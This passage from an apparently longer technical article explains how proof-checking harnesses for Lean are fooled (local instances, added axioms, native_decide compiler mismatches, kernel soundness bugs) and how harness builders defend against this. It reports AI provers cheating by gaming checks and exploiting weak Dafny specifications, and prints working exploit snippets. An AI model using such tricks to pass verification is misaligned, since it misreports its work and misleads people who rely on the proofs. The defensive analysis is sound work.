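| Changed theorem | It keeps the name but replaces the statement with a trivial one | Comparing the theorem's text |
| `#exit` | Lean stops reading before it reaches the theorem | Looking up the theorem by name |
| Added axioms | The proof can use an unproved assumption, such as `False` | The axiom list |
| New syntax or macros | Commands or notation get a new meaning, or code adds theorems the kernel never checked | lean4checker for unchecked theorems, comparing compiled statements for changed meanings |
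| Unsafe definitions | Lean stops checking for circular reasoning | Requiring an ordinary theorem under the expected name |
| Added variables | The theorem gains a hypothesis, possibly a contradictory one | `#check`, which prints the hypothesis |
| Redefined concepts | A name in the statement refers to a new definition | Comparing compiled statements |
| Local instances | A symbol such as `+` refers to a new operation | Comparing compiled statements |
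| Altered prerequisites | A definition supplied with the problem gets a new value | Comparing the definitions behind the statement |

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* does not report how common each pattern was, so it is unclear how much of the cheating a simple check would have prevented. Looking up the theorem and reading its axiom list would have stopped two of the patterns. This check would have prevented most of the cheating if the model mostly added axioms, but it would not have caught the use of local instances.

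The paper illustrates the patterns with a Putnam problem from 2025. S is a nonempty set of positive integers, and whenever it contains n, it also contains every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to show that S contains all positive integers. The local-instance example adds this line before the theorem:

```
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

Now every number "divides" every other number, so S, which has at least one element, must contain every positive integer. The proof takes about a dozen lines, and the theorem's text is identical to the original.

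The description printed beside this example is less convincing because it refers to fake instances for types like `False`. An instance that supplied an element of `False` would need a proof of `False`, whereas redefining an operation needs no such proof.

Comparing the theorem's text with the original would catch two of the other examples. To illustrate redefined concepts, the researchers define a function `pow` that always returns 0 and replace `2025 ^ n` with `pow 2025 n` in the theorem. To illustrate altered prerequisites, they define `year` as 15 and replace 2025 with `year`. Both tricks assume a problem that already used `pow` or `year`, as noted in the code comments. The examples are best read as demonstrations rather than a record of what the model wrote.

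In the unsafe example, the proofs of the theorem and a helper rely on each other. Lean would reject this circular reasoning in ordinary proofs. It also doesn't let an ordinary theorem rely on an unsafe definition, so the example declares the target itself as an `unsafe def` instead of a theorem.

Limperg's thread has an example of the pattern that uses new syntax. Limperg defined a command, `add_false`, that writes a bogus proof of `False` into Lean's environment without sending it to the kernel. Buzzard showed that `#print axioms` reported no axioms for a theorem that used this proof. The next day, Kim Morrison posted a prototype that replayed the stored declarations through the kernel and rejected the bogus one. Mario Carneiro added that a Lean file can easily change what `def` or `#print axioms` means, so a harness shouldn't trust the output of a checking command that runs inside the submitted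 file.

### What a comparison of syntax can miss

Meituan's new check parses the original problem and the model's file into syntax trees, which ignore details such as spacing. It then compares the two strictly and looks for forbidden components. The researchers wrote their own small parser, so the check can inspect a file without running any of its code.

Looking at the target theorem alone would not help, because its syntax tree is the same in Rute's example as in an honest file. A syntax check has to look at everything before the theorem and reject whatever could change the theorem's meaning. It is only as good as its list of such things, and Lean offers many ways to achieve the same effect. For example, this version of Rute's trick never declares an instance:

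```
def otherAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
attribute [local instance] otherAdd
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line is an ordinary definition, and the second tells Lean to use it as an instance. A checker that looked only for instance declarations would miss this. `run_cmd` can run a metaprogram without defining a new macro or command, so searching for `macro` and `elab` won't find all the code that runs while Lean processes the file. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* names the patterns its check targets but leaves the exact rules to the published source code.

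Even familiar commands can change what a statement means. `open` lets a file use short names from a section of the library. `sqrt 2 = 1` is true after `open Nat`, because `Nat.sqrt` rounds down to a whole number, but false after `open Real`, where `sqrt` means the real square root. A checker therefore has to compare the `open` commands too, or at least those in force when Lean reaches the theorem.

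The checker's parser is another possible weak point. Lean's grammar can change as Lean reads a file, and libraries add their own notation, so a small separate parser can only approximate it. If the checker's parser and Lean disagreed about where a comment ends, for instance, the checker could find the correct theorem in text that Lean skips. This would have the same effect as `#exit`, without the suspicious command.

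Banning everything suspicious would reject legitimate proofs. Mathematicians often add an instance recording that a particular number is prime, so that Lean can apply theorems about primes. This is harmless because the author has proved that the number is prime. An instance that redefines divisibility has much the same syntax, so the checker needs Lean's elaborator to determine what kind of thing each instance supplies.

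### Comparing what Lean compiled

The more reliable approach is to let Lean elaborate the original statement in a clean file, then compare the result with the type of the submitted theorem. In Rute's thread, Carneiro suggested a simple version. The person who sets the problem writes the statement as a definition:

```
def Target : Prop := 1 + 0 = 0
```

The harness then has the kernel check whether `foo` has the type `Target`. In the clean file, `+` means addition, so `Target` computes to 1 = 0, while the type of `foo` computes to 0 = 0. The kernel rejects the match. The check doesn't depend on how the model changed the meaning of `+`, so nobody has to list all the ways. If the model had merely given ordinary addition another name, the kernel would correctly accept the match.

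Comparing only the compiled statements can miss a changed definition. If the problem defines `year` as 2025 and the model's file defines it as 15, both compiled statements mention a constant called `year` and look the same. The comparison therefore has to include every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. A Lean tool called comparator automates this.

Someone still has to supply the right reference statement, and evaluators sometimes change it. The Meituan researchers found that some official benchmark statements did not match their intended problems, and replaced them with versions written by LongCat-Flash-Prover, the model they were testing. They check whether a Lean statement matches a problem by having two language models vote. The prover's benchmark scores therefore depend partly on statements it wrote, and comparing its proofs with those statements would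 show no discrepancy.

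## Added axioms and trust in compiled code

A submitted file can contain exactly the right theorem and still prove nothing, because the proof depends on an assumption that the model added. In Lean this takes one line:

```
axiom shortcut : 0 = 1

theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 :=
  absurd shortcut (by decide)
```

The kernel checks only that an axiom is well formed, so it accepts 0 = 1 as an axiom. It can also compute that 0 and 1 are different, and the contradiction proves `False`. In Lean's logic, any proposition follows from `False`, because a proof by cases must handle every case and `False` has none. The library function `absurd` combines these steps to prove 2 = 5.

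Any axiom that Lean can refute makes every statement provable. A false axiom that Lean can't refute doesn't go that far, but it can still make other false statements provable. A model can also declare the target theorem as an axiom and cite it. The model can use any such axiom already in the problem file, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that harnesses forbid axioms in problem files and in everything those files import.

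Lean prints no error or warning for the file above, because mathematicians often have good reasons to assume something. A harness that checks only for errors and `sorry` therefore accepts the file, but the assumption appears in the axiom list. Vamshi and Yang checked the axioms behind DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's PutnamBench proofs. At 128 attempts per problem, they discarded 8 proofs from ordinary sampling and 19 from tree search because the proofs depended on `sorryAx`.

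A proof can have legitimate reasons to add axioms. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) takes two published results as axioms in its Lean proof, so readers have to trust those results and their translation into Lean. Axiom Math's proof-checking service lets a submission use axioms from the problem statement only if the user turns on an option. The submission must then repeat each axiom with the same name and type, so it can't strengthen one.

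### How native_decide turns a computation into an axiom

Some tactics also add axioms. The most important is `native_decide`, which settles a goal by running a program.

Lean calls a proposition p decidable if it has a procedure d that returns true or false, together with a proof that

d(p) = true → p

For example, Lean can decide whether every even number from 4 to 10,000 is a sum of two primes by trying all the possibilities. To prove such a proposition, it's enough to show that the procedure returns true.

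The tactic `decide` does this by unfolding definitions step by step. The elaborator runs the computation first and the kernel then repeats it, so the result depends only on the kernel. With `decide +kernel`, only the kernel runs it.

`native_decide` (also written `decide +native`) compiles the decision procedure d for a proposition p and runs it as an ordinary program. If the program returns true, Lean admits d(p) = true as an axiom, and the kernel never repeats the computation using the logical definitions.

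Up to Lean 4.28, such a proof relied on two general axioms. `Lean.ofReduceBool` states that a Boolean expression equals whatever value its compiled code returns, and the kernel called that code to get the value. `Lean.trustCompiler` marked proofs that relied on this mechanism. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a replacement, which arrived in Lean 4.29. The tactic itself now runs the compiled code and adds a separate axiom for each result, with a name such as `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. Users can click the name to find the tactic that created the axiom.

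Henrik Böving, one of Lean's developers, says compiled code can be several orders of magnitude faster than the kernel. The kernel works on symbolic expressions and has shortcuts for only a few types. For natural numbers, it uses GMP, a library for arithmetic on large integers. Mario Carneiro explained in *Trusting native_decide*, a thread by Voss (2025), that the kernel would have to count in unary for a copy of the natural numbers defined under another name.

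The kernel can barely evaluate some definitions. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an analysis of a trading card game, uses `native_decide` in 145 proofs. Its matrix calculations rely on a looping function that the kernel can't evaluate efficiently, so `decide` fails or times out. The paper describes this as an engineering problem, because someone could rewrite the calculations in a form that the kernel handles well.

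### What one has to trust besides the kernel

*count-catcher* (2026), a tool that proves how many solutions a logical formula has, comes with an unusually careful list of what its theorems depend on. Besides the kernel and the standard axioms, the list contains:

- the Lean compiler
- the runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need, including GMP
- library functions that Lean replaces with faster versions without a proof that they agree
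- the match between the precompiled checker and the definitions that the kernel saw, which Lean doesn't test when it loads the checker.

Much of the trouble has come from replacing a function's compiled version, which Lean allows in three ways. `@[implemented_by]` substitutes another Lean function and requires no proof that the two agree. `@[extern]` substitutes code from outside Lean, usually written in C. `@[csimp]` requires a theorem that the two functions are equal, but the axiom list doesn't show what that theorem depended on.

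Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that `Lean.ofReduceBool` hides all three. The reader has to trust every replacement in the file and its imports, although the name suggests trusting only the compiler, a large but fixed program. Carneiro demonstrated this with a function that is false by definition but true when compiled. The replacement applies only within one section of the file and depends on a bogus equality theorem that cites itself as its proof. Commands that inspect the function afterwards show an ordinary definition and no trace of the replacement.

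Lean's newer axioms show which expression the program evaluated, but not which replacements it used.

### How compiled code has proved False

Suppose a function f returns v on some input x according to its logical definition, while its compiled version returns w. The kernel can prove f(x) = v, and `native_decide` can prove f(x) = w. Together they give

v = f(x) = w

If v and w are different, this is a contradiction, and every theorem follows.

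A model that can write its own replacements can create such a mismatch at will. But Lean users have also found mismatches in the code that comes with Lean:

| Reported | What the program evaluated | By logical definition | When compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | whether a random byte is at least 128 | one fixed answer | varies between runs |
| May 2025 | two readings of a work counter | equal | different |
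| October 2025 | the largest 64-bit integer | 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 | 1 |
| December 2025 | the sum of the list 1, 2, 3, with a stopping point past its end | 6 | 0 |
| 2026 | a one-byte slice far beyond the end of a string | the empty string | the whole string |

The random-byte proof that Carneiro (2023) posted in *soundness bug* was the worst for harnesses because `#print axioms` reported no axioms for it. The proof made the kernel run the same compiled test twice and succeeded if the results were first false and then true, which happened about a quarter of the time. It didn't need `Lean.ofReduceBool` because it called the underlying function directly. Carneiro suggested making that function an axiom so that `#print axioms` would list it. Lean's developers later added `Lean.trustCompiler` to expose such calls.

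The 64-bit error was an ordinary compiler bug, which Irving found through the unit tests of an interval arithmetic library and reported in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (2025). Böving remarked that a function as simple as 0 − x would have revealed it. The developers had a fix within hours, and Irving later confirmed that Lean 4.26.0-rc1 included the fix. Triggering the bug did not require unusual code, so it could have corrupted a proof written in good faith that used 64-bit arithmetic.

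The December error came from a function replaced through `@[implemented_by]`. cmlsharp (2025) explained in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* that the logical definition treated a stopping point beyond the end of a list as the end, while the compiled version returned the starting value unchanged. The fix made both versions return the starting value. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then found that the fixed function could crash for certain starting and stopping points.

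*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* acknowledges that a bug in Lean's code generator could invalidate all 145 of its `native_decide` proofs, but adds that nobody has reported such bugs. People have reported them with `native_decide`, though possibly not in the particular operations the paper uses.

### The heartbeat counter

Robin Arnez posted the May 2025 case in Rute's (2025) thread, *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* The case depends on how Lean represents programs that interact with the outside world.

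In Lean's logic, such a program is a function that takes a token representing the current state of the world and returns a result together with a new token. Lean defined the type of these tokens as `Unit`, which has only one element, so anyone could supply the token themselves and turn an interaction with the world into an ordinary function.

Arnez did this with Lean's heartbeat counter, which measures how much work Lean has done so that it can stop tactics that run too long. The proof reads the counter twice, first with a number as input and then with the same number plus 1 minus 1. In the logic, equal inputs must give equal outputs, so Lean's simplifier proves that the two readings are equal. The compiled code ignores the input and reads the real counter, which advances between the readings, so `native_decide` proves that they differ.

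Rute noticed that the whole argument fits inside a single tactic proof, so a harness that pastes only the model's proof beneath a stored theorem wouldn't stop the trick. Comparing compiled statements wouldn't stop it either, because the statement is unchanged. The trick does show up in the list of axioms the proof uses.

In July, Rute thought that a new version of Lean had fixed the problem. Arnez replied that the compiler had only become better at inlining (inserting a function's code where it is called) and that a slight variation still triggered the problem. Cameron Zwarich, who had a fix pending, wanted to prioritize bugs that reinforcement learning against Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, was likely to run into over those that only a deliberate attacker would find.

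Hiding the definition of the token type, a more obvious repair, would not be enough. It would stop people from making tokens by hand, but as Carneiro explained in the thread started by Voss, a program could still keep an old token and reuse it later. In the logic, this would return the world to its earlier state, but the compiled code would carry on from the present one. Carneiro concluded that Lean must stop representing these programs as functions.

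### Fermat's Last Theorem from a string

The latest mismatch in the table produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Researchers at the security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method.

The bug was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, Lean's low-level function for cutting a piece out of a string. If someone asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned the empty string, but the compiled code returned the original string. Lean's ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it contained text. The researchers used this contradiction to prove the theorem.

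Lean's editor showed its usual blue check marks next to the theorem. The false claim entered through the axiom that `native_decide` added, and Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a kernel bug. `#print axioms` listed that axiom alongside the three standard ones, so a harness that allowed only those three would have rejected the proof.

The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and 4.34.0-rc1 contains the fix. It involved two faults. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describe one as a "use after free", in which the program reads memory it has already released. Lean's developers merged a fix for this about three hours after the report. The other fault was a disagreement between the logical definition and the compiled code, which they took five days to remove.

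### Provers that use native_decide

By December 2025, Lean users had seen `native_decide` in proofs by three AI systems: Harmonic's Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025) considered most of these uses benign. The models tended to use the tactic for fairly small calculations, such as the base cases of an induction.

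This is an impression from reading proofs, not a count, but it fits what the tactic is good for. Nobody in the discussion reported a model using the heartbeat trick or any other mismatch to prove something false. The known exploits therefore prove that the loophole exists, but they are the weakest grade of evidence about what models do.

The heartbeat trick requires several unusual steps in the right order, so a model is unlikely to write it by chance. But the code has been on a public forum since May 2025, and a model might have read it. If a model produced the trick during training, it would work on every theorem. An accidental mismatch seems more likely. It also seems less dangerous, because it helps only when a goal depends on the wrong value. Rute expected faulty replacements to cause most of the real cases, and noted that Lean's developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it.

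### What a ban would cost

Many people who rely on Lean proofs already refuse `native_decide`. Mathlib doesn't allow it, so theorems proved with *count-catcher* can't enter the library as they stand. Meiburg (2025) wrote in *idea* that, to his understanding, Kevin Buzzard and Terence Tao don't accept such proofs either. External checkers can't repeat the computation because they can't access Lean's compiler. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise evaluators to disallow `native_decide` or restrict it carefully.

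A complete ban would exclude some serious mathematics. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) proves its main theorem using 1,215 axioms generated by native computations. Böving gave the example of a certificate that a logical formula has no solution, which can take up hundreds of megabytes. Writing out for the kernel every step of checking the certificate would produce gigabytes of data, which the kernel would also struggle to process.

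Two recent proofs suggest that people can avoid compiled evaluation more often than one might expect. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) shows that no three consecutive numbers up to 10¹⁴ are all powerful (a number is powerful if the square of each of its prime factors divides it). The project forbids `native_decide` and instead splits the range into chunks and uses `decide +kernel`, so the kernel evaluates every computation.

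*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) compares both approaches on the theorem that multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices takes at least 23 multiplications when every entry is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, under the usual rules for such algorithms. Part of the argument rules out 75,327,600 possible starting points for a method with 22 multiplications. Tomar first proved the theorem using compiled code for the largest checks, then produced a second proof in which the kernel evaluates everything. The second proof depends only on the three standard axioms.

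Others argue that `native_decide` should eventually become trustworthy. In the discussion GasStationManager started, Mirek Olšák proposed proving the compiler correct and having the tactic record which unsafe functions it used. Böving said that Lean's developers don't want to repair correctness proofs every time they change the compiler, and preferred adding a separate computation engine that people could trust. Meiburg suggested a version of the tactic that refuses functions replaced through `@[implemented_by]`. That version would have prevented the December 2025 contradiction but not the 64-bit one, which came from the compiler itself.

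Testing also gives some reassurance. *count-catcher*'s checker processed more than twelve million generated and altered certificates and accepted only those with a correct count. The tests covered the inputs that this checker receives, so they provide little evidence about a string position so large that no normal program would use it.

Much of the disagreement is about who writes the code. Böving described `native_decide` as intended for running a procedure that the user already trusts, without letting a third party add to it. That covers a mathematician checking a large certificate, but not a harness that rewards a model for arbitrary proofs, because the model supplies the code that Lean compiles. The Lean Language Reference similarly describes compiled evaluation as generally trustworthy inside a well-tested tactic such as `bv_decide`, which proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers,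 but warns that unrestricted use can create invalid proofs.

A ban seems the better default for a training harness. Small base cases rarely need compiled code, so the ban would do little harm. Kim Morrison, another Lean developer, asked the owners of AI provers to turn the tactic off by default and hoped that new automation would soon handle these small calculations inside the kernel.

### Finding a second proof

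GasStationManager proposed a compromise in which a use of `native_decide` would count as verified once someone proved the same goal without it. The ReplaceNativeDecide tool has Claude Code search for these proofs. Claude tries to replace one use of the tactic at a time with an explicit argument. If simpler attempts fail, Claude is instructed to trace the steps of the computation and prove each one.

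GasStationManager tried it on Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and on a few of Kimina Prover's published miniF2F solutions. All the attempts eventually succeeded, though some took much longer than others. The original proof can stay in the project because it is shorter and runs faster.

The method can confirm a result but can't refute one, because a failed search may mean either that the goal is false or that the computation is too large for the kernel. A harness that gave rewards only after finding a replacement would therefore reject some correct proofs, and it would have to run the search each time. But a proof that exploited the heartbeat counter to establish a false claim would get no reward unless the replacement exploited another loophole.

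### Why banning the name fails

Searching a proof for the word `native_decide` is not a reliable way to enforce a ban on relying on compiled code. `decide +native` does the same thing, and `bv_decide` also relies on compiled code. A file can also use `Lean.ofReduceBool` directly or define a new command that does. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* uses it directly for legitimate reasons, running 25 Boolean checkers outside the kernel without `native_decide`. Rute made the same point about Carneiro's random-byte proof, which called the underlying function by another name.

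*Linter for native_decide* (Rothgang, 2025) proposed an automatic warning in Mathlib for uses of the `native_decide` tactic. Damiano Testa asked whether the warning should look for the `Lean.ofReduceBool` axiom instead, since that axiom makes the tactic risky.

A list of forbidden axioms can also become outdated. A harness that rejected only `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` would have worked up to Lean 4.28 but accepted `native_decide` in 4.29, where the axioms have new names. The safer rule is to reject every axiom except the three standard ones. The Erdős–Mollin–Walsh project applies this rule automatically to every theorem.

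Axiom Math has an option, off by default, that permits the axioms generated by `bv_decide`. A harness that recognized these axioms only by their names would be exploitable, because a model could declare a false axiom with a similar name. To be safe, the harness would itself have to check each axiom's statement and repeat the computation.

### Rocq, Isabelle and Dafny

Other systems have similar features but show them to users in different ways:

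| | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a proof | `sorry` | `Admitted` | `sorry` | a lemma with no body |
| Adding an assumption | `axiom` | `Axiom` | `axiomatization` | `assume` |
| Evaluating with compiled code | `native_decide` | `vm_compute`, `native_compute` | `eval` | no direct equivalent |
| Finding what was assumed | `#print axioms` | `Print Assumptions` | `thm_oracles`, for oracles | `dafny audit` |

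In Rocq, ending a proof with `Admitted` turns the lemma into an axiom, which `Print Assumptions` lists. `Print Assumptions` does not list uses of `vm_compute`, which runs a calculation on a virtual machine, or `native_compute`, which runs it as machine code, because both are part of the kernel's equality test. A user who rejects every extra axiom in Rocq therefore still trusts these compiled evaluators, while the same rule in current versions of Lean excludes `native_decide`.

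Isabelle has oracles, pieces of code that can create a theorem without proving it. Isabelle tags the theorem and everything derived from it with the oracle's name. The `eval` method translates a proposition into a program in the language ML, runs it, and admits the result through an oracle. Users can also tell the translator to replace a function with their own ML code, which carries the same risk as Lean's replaced functions. `sorry` also depends on an oracle, and a normal batch build rejects it unless the user has turned on the `quick_and_dirty` option.

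Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which converts a program and its specification into logical formulas and sends them to an automatic solver. Dafny has no small kernel that checks finished proofs, so users always have to trust the conversion and the solver. The statement `assume P` makes the verifier treat P as true from that point on, so after `assume false` it accepts every later claim on the same path through the program. A harness that rewards successful verification therefore has to reject `assume` statements that the model adds.

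The models in Tan (2026), *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, cheated differently, by learning to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. This partly explains why training on Dafny problems raised the share of programs that passed verification from 2.2% to 58.1%. When Tan removed the vulnerable problems and trained on the rest, allowing several attempts with feedback from the verifier, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

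## Errors in the proof kernel

A proof that matches the original statement and adds no axioms can still be invalid if the kernel has a bug. Between July 22 and August 21, 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for at least six bugs that let someone prove `False` in the official kernel. AI models helped find at least three of them.

A proof of `False` could in principle come from the logic itself, if its rules allowed a contradiction. Every correct kernel would then accept the proof. A type theory in which the type of all types belongs to itself has this flaw (Girard's paradox), and Lean uses a sequence of universes to avoid it. No known proof of `False` in Lean comes from its rules.

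A bug in the kernel's code can make it accept a proof that the rules forbid. If someone exports the proof as text and rechecks it with the same kernel in a fresh process, the kernel accepts it again, but a kernel with different code may reject it.

Lean runs a file's metaprograms in the same process as the kernel, with shared memory, so a metaprogram can also tamper with that process. It can give the kernel an object that no ordinary Lean program could build, or bypass the kernel altogether, as Limperg's `add_false` command did. Exporting the proof as text usually defeats this, because the text doesn't preserve the damaged object.

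(The string bug that Trail of Bits found belongs to none of these groups. There the false claim came in as an axiom, and the kernel made no mistake.)

Lean's (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0 sort kernel fixes in a similar way, by whether the bug affects users of comparator, which rechecks an exported copy of the proof:

| Fix | What the kernel failed to do | Affects comparator users? |
|---|---|---|
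| #14498 | Reject stray variables in the value of an `opaque` declaration | No |
| #14577 | Check some arguments inside nested inductive types | Yes |
| #14613 | Recognize some universe expressions that may turn out to be `Prop`, the universe of propositions | Yes |
| #14616 | Stop users from taking names that the kernel uses for its own constructions | No |

### A natural number that is neither small nor large

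James Hanson's malformed number is the clearest example of tampering. In January 2026, Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, posted a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that begins with this line:

```
unsafe def badNatUnsafe : ℕ := unsafeCast (-4294967296 : ℤ)
```

`unsafeCast` makes compiled code treat a value of one type as a value of another, here a negative integer as a natural number. A metaprogram then puts the result into a definition called `badNat` and sends that definition to the kernel.

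The kernel has fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers, and this object confuses it. Let M be 2⁶³ − 1. The kernel accepts proofs of both of these statements:

- `badNat` is not less than or equal to M.
- M is not less than `badNat`.

Every natural number satisfies one of the two inequalities, so the statements contradict each other and Fermat's Last Theorem follows. `#print axioms` lists only `propext`.

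The proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, which checks submitted proofs against a reference file. Both load Lean's compiled .olean files, which preserve the malformed object. Comparator rejected the proof. It exported the number as text, which turned it into 4294967296, an ordinary number smaller than M, and made the first of the two statements false.

Hanson wasn't sure whether to call this a soundness bug. In the same thread, GasStationManager, who maintains SafeVerify, thought it felt like one because a kernel that handles natural numbers natively should do so robustly. Henrik Böving disagreed because the kernel assumes other parts of Lean have built its input properly, and it can't check every memory address it reads. Böving expected that someone could also craft .olean files that point to the wrong memory, or expressions that have a false hash code (a short number computed from an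 expression and used by the kernel for quick comparisons). Böving suspected that Rocq's kernel makes similar assumptions.

Böving's position is hard to avoid in practice, since no program can defend itself against code that writes to its memory. But it considerably narrows the guarantee. If a harness runs a model's metaprograms and the kernel in one process, a correct kernel is not enough, because the model's code can break the conditions the kernel's correctness depends on.

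GasStationManager changed SafeVerify within six hours. The tool already banned `unsafe` definitions, but it checked for them after replaying the file through the kernel, and the replay skips them. Checking before the replay caught the exploit.

Exploiting the bug behind fix #14498 also required a metaprogram in the kernel's own process. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An `opaque` declaration hides its value from later computations, but the kernel must still check it once. The kernel rejected free variables, which nothing in the declaration introduces, in definitions and theorems but not in the values of `opaque` declarations. Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.32.1 play down the danger on the grounds that a metaprogram in this position already has "other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted.

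### The Collatz "disproof"

Bugs that survive export are more serious because they defeat the usual precaution against tampering. Lean 4's kernel had a soundness bug in its arithmetic in 2022, but the case that drew wide attention came in July 2026.

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it.

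On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof, with no `sorry`, that the conjecture is false. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported it as issue #14576. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, later published *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to excerpts posted by skybrian, the developers had a fix one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed and improved the fix, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

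Kumar does not seem to have meant to deceive anyone for long. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post about a bet between two formal methods specialists, describes the Collatz disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. According to the post, everyone who reviewed the disproof could tell it was a cheat, and so could Claude.

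### The argument that nobody checked

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type is one defined by listing its constructors, the ways to build its values. It is nested if a constructor stores values of the new type inside another inductive type. Here is a harmless example:

```
inductive Box (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | wrap : α → Box α n

inductive Tree where
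  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Box Tree 5 → Tree
```

A `Box` holds one value of type α and carries a number n as a label. `Tree` is nested because `node` stores a tree inside a `Box`.

To check `Tree`, the kernel replaces `Box Tree 5` with an auxiliary type, which has a constructor that takes a `Tree`, and checks the two types together. The 5 doesn't appear in the auxiliary type because n is a phantom parameter, meaning that no constructor field mentions it. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but not the original `Box Tree 5`, so it never checked that 5 was a natural number.

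If someone writes `Box Tree "five"` in an ordinary Lean file, the elaborator reports an error because "five" is a string, and the declaration never reaches the kernel. Only a metaprogram could trigger the bug, because it can skip the elaborator, construct the finished declaration itself and send it directly to the kernel.

In the exploit, the unchecked argument was a malformed projection, an expression that reads a field from a structure. *Test "nested-unused-param"* reproduces it in Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many Lean kernels on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. The expression reads the first field of a structure called C, but the value it reads from belongs to an unrelated structure, W. The result is whatever W stores in that position, labeled with the type of C's field. Security researchers call this type confusion. After accepting the declaration, the kernel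 treats it as well typed, and the exploit can use it to prove `False`.

A correct kernel has to check the argument even though it later discards it, and that is what the fix does.

Every object in this proof was properly built, unlike Hanson's number. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, states that the exploit did not use `unsafeCast`, altered .olean files, or the option that turns off the kernel's check. The kernel accepted the declaration by its normal route with all checks on. The entry gives the bug a severity of 6.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected. Comparator also accepted the proof, according to Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.32.2.

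### How the proof also passed nanoda

The Collatz proof had also passed nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust without using the official kernel's code. Nanoda is the main external checker for Lean. It did check the argument that the official kernel skipped, but an older version did not verify that the structure named in a projection matched the value being read, so it accepted the malformed expression.

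The Collatz proof combined these two unrelated bugs. The one position that the official kernel never examined held an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. A file with a separate bogus proof for each kernel would fail, because each kernel would reject the proof meant for the other.

VulnCheck's entry attributes both faults to the official kernel. De Moura attributes the projection fault to nanoda, which seems more likely because the official fix works by type-checking the argument. That fix would not have helped if the type checker accepted mismatched projections.

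Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so the newest version of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had read the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs of this kind, which would explain why several people found them at around the same time.

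Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, responds to the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the Machine Logic blog. He points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that another could turn up tomorrow.

### A cache that made the order of questions matter

The next bugs came within weeks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported one that the company's internal models had found, and an OpenAI agent then produced two exploits for it.

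The bug involves the kernel's test for definitional equality, which is not always transitive. The kernel may accept that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to accept that a equals c. On its own, this failure can only make the kernel reject valid proofs.

To save time, the kernel stored terms it had found equal in groups. Once it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, all three were in one group, and a comparison of a with c could succeed even though it failed without those earlier comparisons. The kernel's result therefore depended on what it had checked before.

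None of these positive answers was false, since a really does equal c if both links hold. The contradiction came from getting different answers to the same question at different moments. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes how one exploit arranged this:

1. For every inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, the function behind recursion and induction on that type. It works out the recursor's type in one pass and its computation rule in another.

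2. The exploit declares a type with a constructor argument that counts as recursive only if a equals c. The kernel says yes in the pass for the type and no in the pass for the rule.

3. The recursor's type now promises four arguments to a certain function, including an induction hypothesis. The computation rule supplies only three, without the hypothesis, so the next argument lands in the wrong place.

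4. With the arguments shifted, a proposition computes to the type of Booleans. It then has two distinguishable proofs, `true` and `false`. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so `True` and `False` become interchangeable.

The cache also compared hash codes before looking at the groups. These codes depend on the internal names the kernel gives to temporary variables, and the exploit contains constants chosen so that the codes of different terms match during the first pass but not the second. The fix replaced the groups with a plain record of the pairs the kernel had compared.

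### Reading data out of a proof

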